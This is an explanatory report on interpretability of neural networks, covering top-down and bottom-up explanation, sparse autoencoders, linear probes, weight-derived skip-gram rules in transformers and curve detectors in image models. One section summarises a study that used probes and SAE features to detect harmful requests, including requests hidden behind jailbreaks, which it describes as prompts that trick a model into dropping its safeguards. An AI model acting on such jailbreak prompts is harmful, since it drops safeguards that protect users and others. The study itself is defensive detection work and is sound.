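# Connecting top-down and bottom-up explanations of neural networks

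## What do "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean when explaining a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Instead of writing the steps by hand, its makers train it, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The resulting program works, but its makers can't say how. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to explain such programs in terms a person can follow. Those in its mechanistic branch look for the computation itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

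The top-down strategy takes the representations a network has learned, which are the numbers it computes as it runs, and splits them into parts that can each be understood separately. The bottom-up strategy starts from explicit inputs, such as words or pixels, whose meaning is already clear, and works out step by step how the network combines them. The terms keep these meanings throughout this report, but other authors use them differently, often in ways that contradict one another.

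### The parts of a transformer

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input. A neuron is a single hidden unit, which produces one activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

Most of the work on connecting the two strategies concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. That embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. At any depth, then,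 the stream is just a sum:

$$x_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and MLP layers of block $l$ add. After the last block, the unembedding step converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that run in parallel. A head computes how much weight to give each token up to the current one, then uses those weights to bring a transformed version of the information at those tokens to the current position. The weights and the transformed information are computed separately. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They pass the stream at that position through a large bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and add the result back to the stream. In a transformer,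 "neuron" means one of these MLP units.

A model with no layers, which only embeds a token and unembeds it again, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't learn anything that depends on a word further back. The model needs attention to use earlier context.

The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason for the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations.

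### One feature, reached from both ends

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One simple example is a feature in the output of a first-layer attention head. The feature activates on the word "then" if the right context comes before it.

To explain the feature top-down, one takes it as given, runs the model over a lot of text and sorts the passages by how strongly the feature responds. Among the strongest are "If that's his attitude, then", "If you want to take the risk, then" and a sentence about a funeral home. All three open with "If" and lead to "then". A further calculation of how much each earlier token contributed to the response singles out "If".

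The bottom-up explanation can start from the vocabulary, without using the passages. In the first layer, each input embedding belongs to a known token, so the weights alone give two numbers: how strongly an earlier token would increase the feature if the head attended to it, and how strongly the current token makes the head attend to that earlier token. When the earlier token is "If", the first number is 0.139, and the second is highest when the current token is "then" (0.132), "Then" (0.089) or "you" (0.088). Together, the two numbers describe the feature as a product of known words, with "If" earlier and "then" now. This kind of description is called a skip-gram rule.

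Both methods find "If" and "then", but they give slightly different information. The sorted passages show what happens in real text, and the reader has to interpret them. The three passages fit both "conditional sentences" and "the word *If* followed by the word *then*", so they aren't enough to tell which of these two readings is right. A sentence like "Suppose it rains, then" would distinguish them, because it is conditional but doesn't contain "If". The weights identify specific tokens, including some that nobody would guess from the passages. For example, the next entry in the list pairs an earlier "Both" with the fragment "én", though it's unclear whether that pair matters in ordinary English.

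This example combines the two strategies. Friedman and colleagues got the feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. So the calculation from words explained a unit that a top-down method had already supplied. A purely bottom-up account would also have had to find the unit. The first layer is also the easiest place to try this, because no earlier layer comes between the head and the tokens. In higher layers, the same kind of rule tended to fit worse, and each feature needed more rules.

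Top-down work starts with activations that are certainly in the network but must find out what their parts mean, while bottom-up work starts with meanings but must show that the network really combines them as the explanation describes. Both approaches also apply to networks that don't process language. In an image classifier, the explicit inputs are pixels, which one might combine into edges, then fur and a snout, then a dog's head. In a network that scores loan applications, the inputs would be named variables such as income and debt.

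### How other authors use the two words

The best-known use of these terms is in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then monitors or changes them. Zou and colleagues call this approach top-down. They call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up, and describe it in terms of neurons and circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. The contrast comes from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains cognition through connections between individual neurons and another through the activity of whole populations of neurons.

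That scheme separates top from bottom by the size of the unit, so a neuron, being small, sits at the bottom. In the sense used here, an analysis that starts from a neuron is top-down, because it starts inside the network with a unit whose meaning isn't known in advance. The two usages still overlap, since an appendix to *Representation Engineering* also pairs bottom-up with composition and top-down with decomposition. It calls for "staircases" between the levels.

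At about the same time, the words took on a different meaning, in which top-down research starts from a hypothesis. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, also calls mechanistic interpretability bottom-up, but because it studies small pieces without a theory in advance. The concern is that researchers who start from a hypothesis may find apparent evidence for it even when it is wrong. For example, a researcher who expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector might fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations of some layer. The probe may succeed one layer too early, where the network has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well.

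Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, draw much the same distinction but doubt that the supposedly theory-free side is free of theory, because researchers still choose which components to examine, which conditions to perturb and which behaviours count as responses. That seems right, so "no prior theory" is a weak basis for a definition.

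Classifying a method by the size of what it studies usually gives the same answer as classifying it by whether it starts from prior theory, so mixing the two criteria did little harm for a while. The criteria conflict for sparse autoencoders. Their use of whole activation vectors seems top-down in Zou's sense, but they find concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, which seems bottom-up in Olah's. Several papers from 2026 call them bottom-up. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does so because the method recovers structure "without imposing strong semantic priors". *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) groups it with circuit analysis as too microscopic for abstract psychological concepts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers,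 also classes it as bottom-up and mechanistic.

Two papers from 2026 give closely related tools opposite labels. For sparse autoencoders, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls picking a feature and reading its strongest examples bottom-up, and calls picking a concept and searching for matching features top-down. The "If … then" example illustrated that same bottom-up procedure as top-down. *UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) bases its own method on the idea of the sparse autoencoder and calls the result top-down, citing Zou.

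Other papers use the terms differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses "top-down" to mean listing candidate algorithms before looking at the data. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) bases the distinction on the amount of text involved, with single tokens at the bottom and whole passages of a given genre at the top.

In a survey of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) mention top-down and bottom-up as one earlier way of dividing the field, but they put more weight on a clearer distinction between reverse engineering and concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers start with components and work out what role each plays, while in concept-based work they start with a role and look for the components that fill it. This distinction is useful but differs from the one discussed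 here, because reverse engineering includes both sparse autoencoders, which begin with activations, and the tables that Elhage and colleagues compute from the weights of one-layer models, which begin with tokens.

| Source | Top-down | Bottom-up | In the senses used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses used here | Split learned representations into parts | Combine explicit inputs into features | |
| Zou and colleagues | Concepts as patterns across many neurons | Neurons and circuits | Representation engineering is top-down; circuit work can be either |
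| Yu and colleagues | Probe or steer with preset concepts | Recover structure from activations | Both top-down |
| Meng and colleagues | Concept first, then matching features | Feature first, then its strongest examples | Both top-down |
| Liu and colleagues | Behaviour first, explained through representations | Basic units such as neurons | Mostly top-down on both sides |
| *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* | Candidate algorithms first | Data first | Cuts across both |
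| *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* | Genres and other long stretches of text | Effects of neurons on single tokens | Both top-down |
| Sharkey and colleagues, in their own terms | Concept-based: role first, then components | Reverse engineering: components first, then role | Concept-based work is top-down; reverse engineering can be either |

Readers of this literature can classify a method by what it starts with rather than by its label. A method that starts with activations is top-down in this report's sense, even if the units are small and the researchers have few preconceptions. Some recent overviews divide the field differently. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic interpretability, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates the study of finished models from the design of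 models that are transparent by construction.

### Signal flow, and the scope of an explanation

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" describe the order in which a researcher explains a network, which needn't match the direction its signals travel. Neuroscientists also use "top-down" in a different sense, for signals that travel from higher brain areas back to lower ones. In a transformer, signals run one way, from the token embeddings through the layers to the scores for the next token, and a generated token can affect later computation only by being added to the input. Sorting the activations of the "If … then" feature is top-down even though the feature is in the first attention layer, close to the input. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output, run from output back to input, but they are neither top-down nor bottom-up because they don't split up the representations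 in between or build anything out of the inputs.

Scope is also a separate choice. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining a single decision from explaining how a network handles a general class of problems, and both strategies can be used for both purposes. Someone working top-down can list the features active on one sentence or try to catalogue every feature the model has. Someone working bottom-up can measure what "If" and "then" jointly contributed in one sentence or look for rules that cover all text.

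The scores for "If" and "then" are the general kind, since they depend on the weights and not on any particular sentence. But they don't determine how strongly the feature activates in a given sentence. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see, so if a long stretch of text separates the two words, or another word attracts more of the attention, the feature can be weak or inactive even though both words are present.

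## How are a network's internal representations broken into parts?

The "If … then" feature came from a sparse autoencoder, which is one way to find the parts that a top-down explanation needs. Researchers can choose a concept and look for the direction in activation space that corresponds to it, or they can have an algorithm propose directions and then work out what each one means.

### Finding a direction for a known concept

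Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between true and false statements. They write a few hundred of each, run the model on every statement and save the activations at one layer. Each statement is now a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The simplest way to separate the two groups is to subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

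Here $\bar{h}_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation vector over the true statements and $\bar{h}_{\text{false}}$ is the average over the false ones. A common alternative is a linear probe, which computes $w \cdot h + b$ for an activation vector $h$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the number $b$ until the result is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The direction is then $w$. Researchers often call a direction found either way a concept vector.

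Researchers can read the concept in a new sentence by computing $v \cdot h$, which is larger the further the activations lie along the direction. They can steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while it runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observing how the output changes. Steering is better evidence that later layers respond to the information, because reading shows only that it is present. However, a large $\alpha$ can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

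The representation reading of Zou and colleagues follows this pattern, using prompts to control what the model is doing when they record its activations. For a concept such as morality, they put each passage into a template that tells the model to consider the amount of morality in the passage and ends with "The amount of morality is", so that the model is about to give a judgement. For a process such as honesty, they run the same material with one prompt that calls for the process and one that doesn't. A linear method, typically principal component analysis, then finds the main direction along which the recorded activations differ. By increasing honesty with these methods, they raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model.

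Zou and colleagues describe most of this as unsupervised, because the passages need no labels and the model can even generate them. But somebody still has to write the name of the concept into the template. The main assumption behind all these methods is that the researcher already has the concept. A probe for honesty won't find a concept that nobody thought of. The probe will also pick up anything else that differs between the two groups, so if the true statements are shorter, the direction partly measures length.

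### Why not just use the neurons?

When researchers have no particular concept to look for, the obvious parts to start with are individual neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

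The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each of $m$ features its own direction, with $m$ much larger than $d$ and a little interference between them. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. That seems plausible for text, since a sentence about Korean grammar is unlikely to also be about HTTP or funeral homes. Each neuron would then take part in many features, and so look polysemantic.

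Superposition requires features to combine by addition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image model and three pictures: an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. Adding the model's activations for the first two pictures gives roughly its activations for the third. Adding raw pixels doesn't produce a similar match across the paper's examples, so the additivity must come from the network's processing. This supports the idea that activations are sums of parts, although it doesn't show that there are more parts than dimensions.

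Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample, in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, of which exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty when A is present, but must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

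*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Most unsupervised methods are still based on this hypothesis, although some recent work finds MLP neurons more interpretable than it would suggest.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few features out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap way to attempt it with a neural network. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation vector:

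$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The vector $x$ holds the $n$ activations from one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows, one for each dictionary entry, and $m$ is normally several times larger than $n$. The biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry is either off or has a positive strength. The resulting vector $f$ lists the $m$ strengths. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction of entry $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the active directions weighted by their strengths. People usually call the entries features too, though they may not match anything the network itself uses.

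Training adjusts all the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

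A toy example shows why the second term is necessary. Three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero. An activation equal to the first direction is therefore reconstructed exactly by the coefficients (1, 0, 0) and also by (2, 1, 1), because the extra unit of each direction cancels out. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, and only this difference gives the description with a single active part a lower loss.

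Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty than adding up their strengths, but a count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could lower the sum of strengths without using fewer features by making every strength tiny and every decoder direction long, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions at one. Penalizing the sum also reduces the strength of features that really are present. Later designs avoid this problem. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest strengths, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

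Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for dictionary learning before settling on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They chose it partly because it scales better. They also worried that a very powerful algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to extract features.

### From activations to labels

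"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) describes an experiment that is now mostly of historical interest, though later work still follows its steps. The researchers ran a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons over text and collected 8 billion activation vectors. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on these vectors and studied one with 4,096 in detail. For each feature, they gathered the passages that activated it, measured its effects on the model's output, and tried to work out what it represented. They argued that the typical feature was easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

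Feature dictionaries grew quickly. By mid-2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. People can't read the examples that most strongly activate each of 16 million features, so language models now write most of the labels.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, describe how researchers usually score such labels. A language model is given passages that activate the feature at various strengths, plus some that don't activate it, and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to estimate how active the feature is in each of a set of unmarked passages. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. Averaging this score over all features can mislead, because a dictionary could score very well by having thousands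 of easily explained features for particular word pairs, even if a few uninterpretable ones were active all the time and did nearly all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore prefer to weight each feature by how often it is active.

A label can also fit a feature's top examples and still be wrong. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models propose several explanations for a feature, write new sentences to test each one and revise the explanations according to how the feature responded. One feature in the model Qwen3-4b, from a transcoder (a close relative of the SAE), had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In the tests it detected "can't" but didn't respond at all to "won't" or "don't". Another, from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, had a label about multithreading and locks. It responded to locking commands in Python, C++ and Java code but not to a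 sentence about turning the lock on a door.

Han and colleagues also measured how often new text written from a label activated the feature. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, labels from the standard pipeline scored 0.75 and theirs scored 0.97. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, the scores were 0.12 and 0.67. They sampled only ten features per layer, so the figures are rough, but the standard labels did much worse at layer 23 than at layer 3 in all three models. Readable top examples are weak evidence in any case, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce some.

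### Do people find the parts easier to recognize?

In Bricken and colleagues' comparison with neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 units by hand. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, collecting 16,835 responses from 481 online participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images on the left, and had to choose which of two images in the middle belonged with those on the right. This is easy when the images on the right share an obvious pattern, such as yellow trams, but people are closer to guessing when the unit responds to a mixture of things.

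One group of participants saw neurons and the other saw dictionary directions from the same two networks. The group that saw dictionary directions did better, and the gap grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 appeared more interpretable than the other network only when the units were dictionary directions.

This is good evidence that directions across many neurons can be easier to recognize than single neurons, but it concerns SAEs only indirectly. Colin and colleagues built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorization, an older method that approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. They chose it partly because it is more stable than SAE training. The images also came from the top of each unit's activation range, where units tend to be easiest to interpret. Smith and colleagues note that weak SAE activations often don't seem interpretable.

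### Is there one right dictionary?

Researchers choose an SAE's size, and different sizes give different features. This would matter little if a larger SAE found all of a smaller one's features plus some extras, or if the features stopped changing above a certain size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any SAE's set of features could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further.

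One study tested whether SAE dictionaries were complete by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. It used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries. If adding a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, that dictionary was missing information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the sum now includes it twice. The study found many features of both kinds. Small dictionaries therefore leave some features out. For example, 657 of the entries in the 1,536-entry dictionary had no close match in the 768-entry one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

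Large dictionaries have a different problem, caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each color and each shape, describes a blue square with two active features. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, describes it with one active feature. The penalty therefore pushes training toward the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is plainly made of "blue" and "square".

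Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether this happens in practice. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE captured only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces don't add up to the whole feature.

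Leask and colleagues conclude that making SAEs bigger is unlikely to find canonical parts, though they leave open whether such parts exist. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Even two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values often share fewer than half of their features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with common and clear-cut features the most stable. In a failure known as absorption, a general feature doesn't activate in some cases it should cover. For example, a "starts with S" feature might not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents that it starts with S.

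If we explained the "Einstein" feature in terms of explicit inputs such as words, we would be explaining one dictionary's way of dividing up the activations, and another dictionary may not contain that feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. The difference between the activations and their reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and none of the features describe it. To see how much this error matters, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

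Many papers report the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through the model ruins its predictions, so the denominator is huge and almost any SAE scores well. If a model has a loss of 2, an SAE raises it to 3 and zeroing raises it to 13, then the SAE "recovers" 91%, even though 3 is a very bad loss for a model that normally has a loss of 2. Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary has only as many entries as GPT-2 small's residual stream has dimensions, yet it recovers 91.5%, compared with 98% for their largest.

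A better way to measure how much an SAE worsens a model's predictions is to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE in it. Loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows, so the last small improvements take most of the compute, and a small increase in loss can cancel the benefit of most of it. With OpenAI's 16-million-entry dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

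*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives newer figures for the loss of nine models with and without an SAE. These figures allow a rough version of the same comparison between models of the same family.

| Model | Loss | Increase from the SAE | Loss with the SAE | Loss of the smaller model, without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 | 3.190 (Pythia-1.4B) |
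| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.965 | 3.107 (Gemma-2-2B) |

With an SAE inserted at one place, Pythia-6.9B predicts slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B, a model a fifth of its size. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so this is equivalent to losing roughly four fifths of the training compute. Gemma-2-9B does better, losing a bit more than a third of its lead over the 2B model. Part of the degradation seems fixable. Sending the single direction of greatest variation around the SAE instead of through it lowers the increase in loss for Pythia-6.9B to 0.213, just enough to put it ahead of the 1.4B model again, and reduces the increase for Qwen-2.5-7B by 44%. These measurements use 256 text sequences per model and one random seed, so the near-tie between the two Pythia models is weak evidence of how they compare.

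The compute scale also has drawbacks. It needs a series of comparable models, which often don't exist, and it measures only how much the SAE loses, not whether its features are useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on practical tasks.

### SAEs against simple probes

Smith and colleagues reported one such practical test in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were on the way to explaining models, they should already make possible something that was hard before. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden behind jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The training set had 4,046 examples. They used another 3,850, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks, to test how well detection carried over to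 unfamiliar cases.

They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar cases in particular, because a detector that uses only a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use every dimension. But an ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. Detectors needed more than a single SAE feature to fit the training set, and those that used around 20 did fit it but were noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar cases. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

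It is less clear why this happened. Perhaps "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly. Part of the reason is that the SAE discards information that matters mostly on unfamiliar data. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar examples.

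Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a single task is limited evidence. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and also found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these contests give the researcher the concept in advance, which is the situation that suits a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly recommends supervised methods for a known target and SAEs for finding out what features exist. An imperfect SAE can still point to something nobody was looking for. In Smith and colleagues' own project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful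 one contained only instructions, so any probe could have relied on punctuation instead of harmfulness. They fixed the data before running the comparison, so the winning linear probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also uncover flaws like this, for example by searching ordinary text for the passages to which a linear probe responds most strongly. This weakens the example, though not the whole argument, because the search still starts from a probe for a concept that somebody chose. Defenders of dictionaries need a case in which a dictionary reveals something important that simpler methods miss, and benchmarks with known answers are poorly suited to providing one. Google DeepMind (2025) has kept making these tools, releasing Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. It suggested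 using the collection to debug unexpected behavior and audit AI agents.

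## How are features built up from explicit inputs?

Inputs such as the word "good" or an income of $40,000 need no labels, unlike SAE features. The hard part of bottom-up work is following these inputs through the network. Researchers have tried multiplying out the weights, rebuilding a piece of a network by hand, and removing inputs to see how the output changes. They have also trained networks meant to be readable from the start.

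### Reading rules off the weights

Most weights are hard to interpret because they connect one unlabelled list of numbers to another. But if you multiply together all the weights on a path from the tokens to the next-token scores, the result connects known things to known things. Elhage and colleagues did this for a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layer. Leaving out normalization and word order, the scores for the token that follows position $i$ are

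$$\text{scores}_i = W_U e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. $W^h_{OV}$ is the transformation that head $h$ applies to the information it moves, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output, which can learn pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Every other term is a path through one head.

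The attention shares come from a different product, $e_i^\top W^h_{QK}\, e_j$, which scores each pair of a current token and an earlier one. The head then converts these scores into shares that add up to one.

Each head therefore has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One holds these attention scores, and the other lists how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the score of each next token. Large entries in both tables give a skip-gram rule like the one for "If … then", except that it promotes a next token instead of an SAE feature. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" promote "nes", as in "Knesset".

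Most heads in these small models mainly copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads tended to raise the score of whatever token they attended to. Some of the copying makes up for quirks in how software splits text into tokens. "Ralph" is usually one token when a space comes before it but two, "R" and "alph", when there is no space. Some heads attend from the token "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

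The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its attention depends on "keep" and the current word, but the words it promotes depend only on "keep", so it can't match "mind" with "in" and "bay" with "at". This would be hard to guess from a list of the head's strongest examples.

Even in this simple model, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each table 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression, where nothing about the algorithm is mysterious but there is far too much of it to hold in mind. Each token's share of attention also still depends on the other tokens, but one can get around this by running the model once, recording the attention shares and holding them fixed. The scores are then an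 exact sum of one contribution per token and path.

MLP layers break this sum. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ is 1 if "not" is present and $y$ is 1 if "good" is present. The neuron outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. There is no natural way to divide that 1 between "not" and "good", so a table with one entry per token can't describe the neuron. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models and called this a major weakness of their work.

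A different problem is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all, so with 12 heads per layer there are 13 options per layer and 169 paths through two layers. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers, which gives about 23 trillion paths even without its MLPs. Heads in the second layer also compare positions that already contain information from other positions, so a rule about where to attend can involve four tokens instead of two.

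Models with two attention layers can develop induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. This works for so many tokens that describing it with rules about particular tokens would take an enormous list. Describing it briefly requires an intermediate idea, "the token before this one", which isn't one of the explicit inputs.

### Writing a curve detector by hand

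The best-studied example of building features up from pixels is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, its first layer consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. These neurons' weights connect directly to pixels, so one can interpret the weights by looking at them. In later layers, one has to work out what the neurons detect before one can interpret the weights between them.

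Ten neurons a few layers further up respond to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Curve Detectors* by drawing artificial curves and varying their angle and radius. Each neuron responded most to one orientation and less as the curve rotated away from it. For one neuron, Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron strongly reliably contained a curve, but its weak responses were less reliably tied to curves. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity, by a measure that gives stronger activations more weight. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

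The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), explains how the network builds these detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters combine into rough lines, which combine into clean lines and early curves, which combine into the final curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from simpler detectors placed along the shape it detects. An arch detector, for instance, would have positive weights from a horizontal line detector at the top and sloping line detectors at the sides. The network repeats the same arrangement at different angles, so someone who understands one detector mostly understands the others. The whole circuit has around 50,000 weights, but Shah estimates that this repetition cuts the material to be understood by a factor of about 50.

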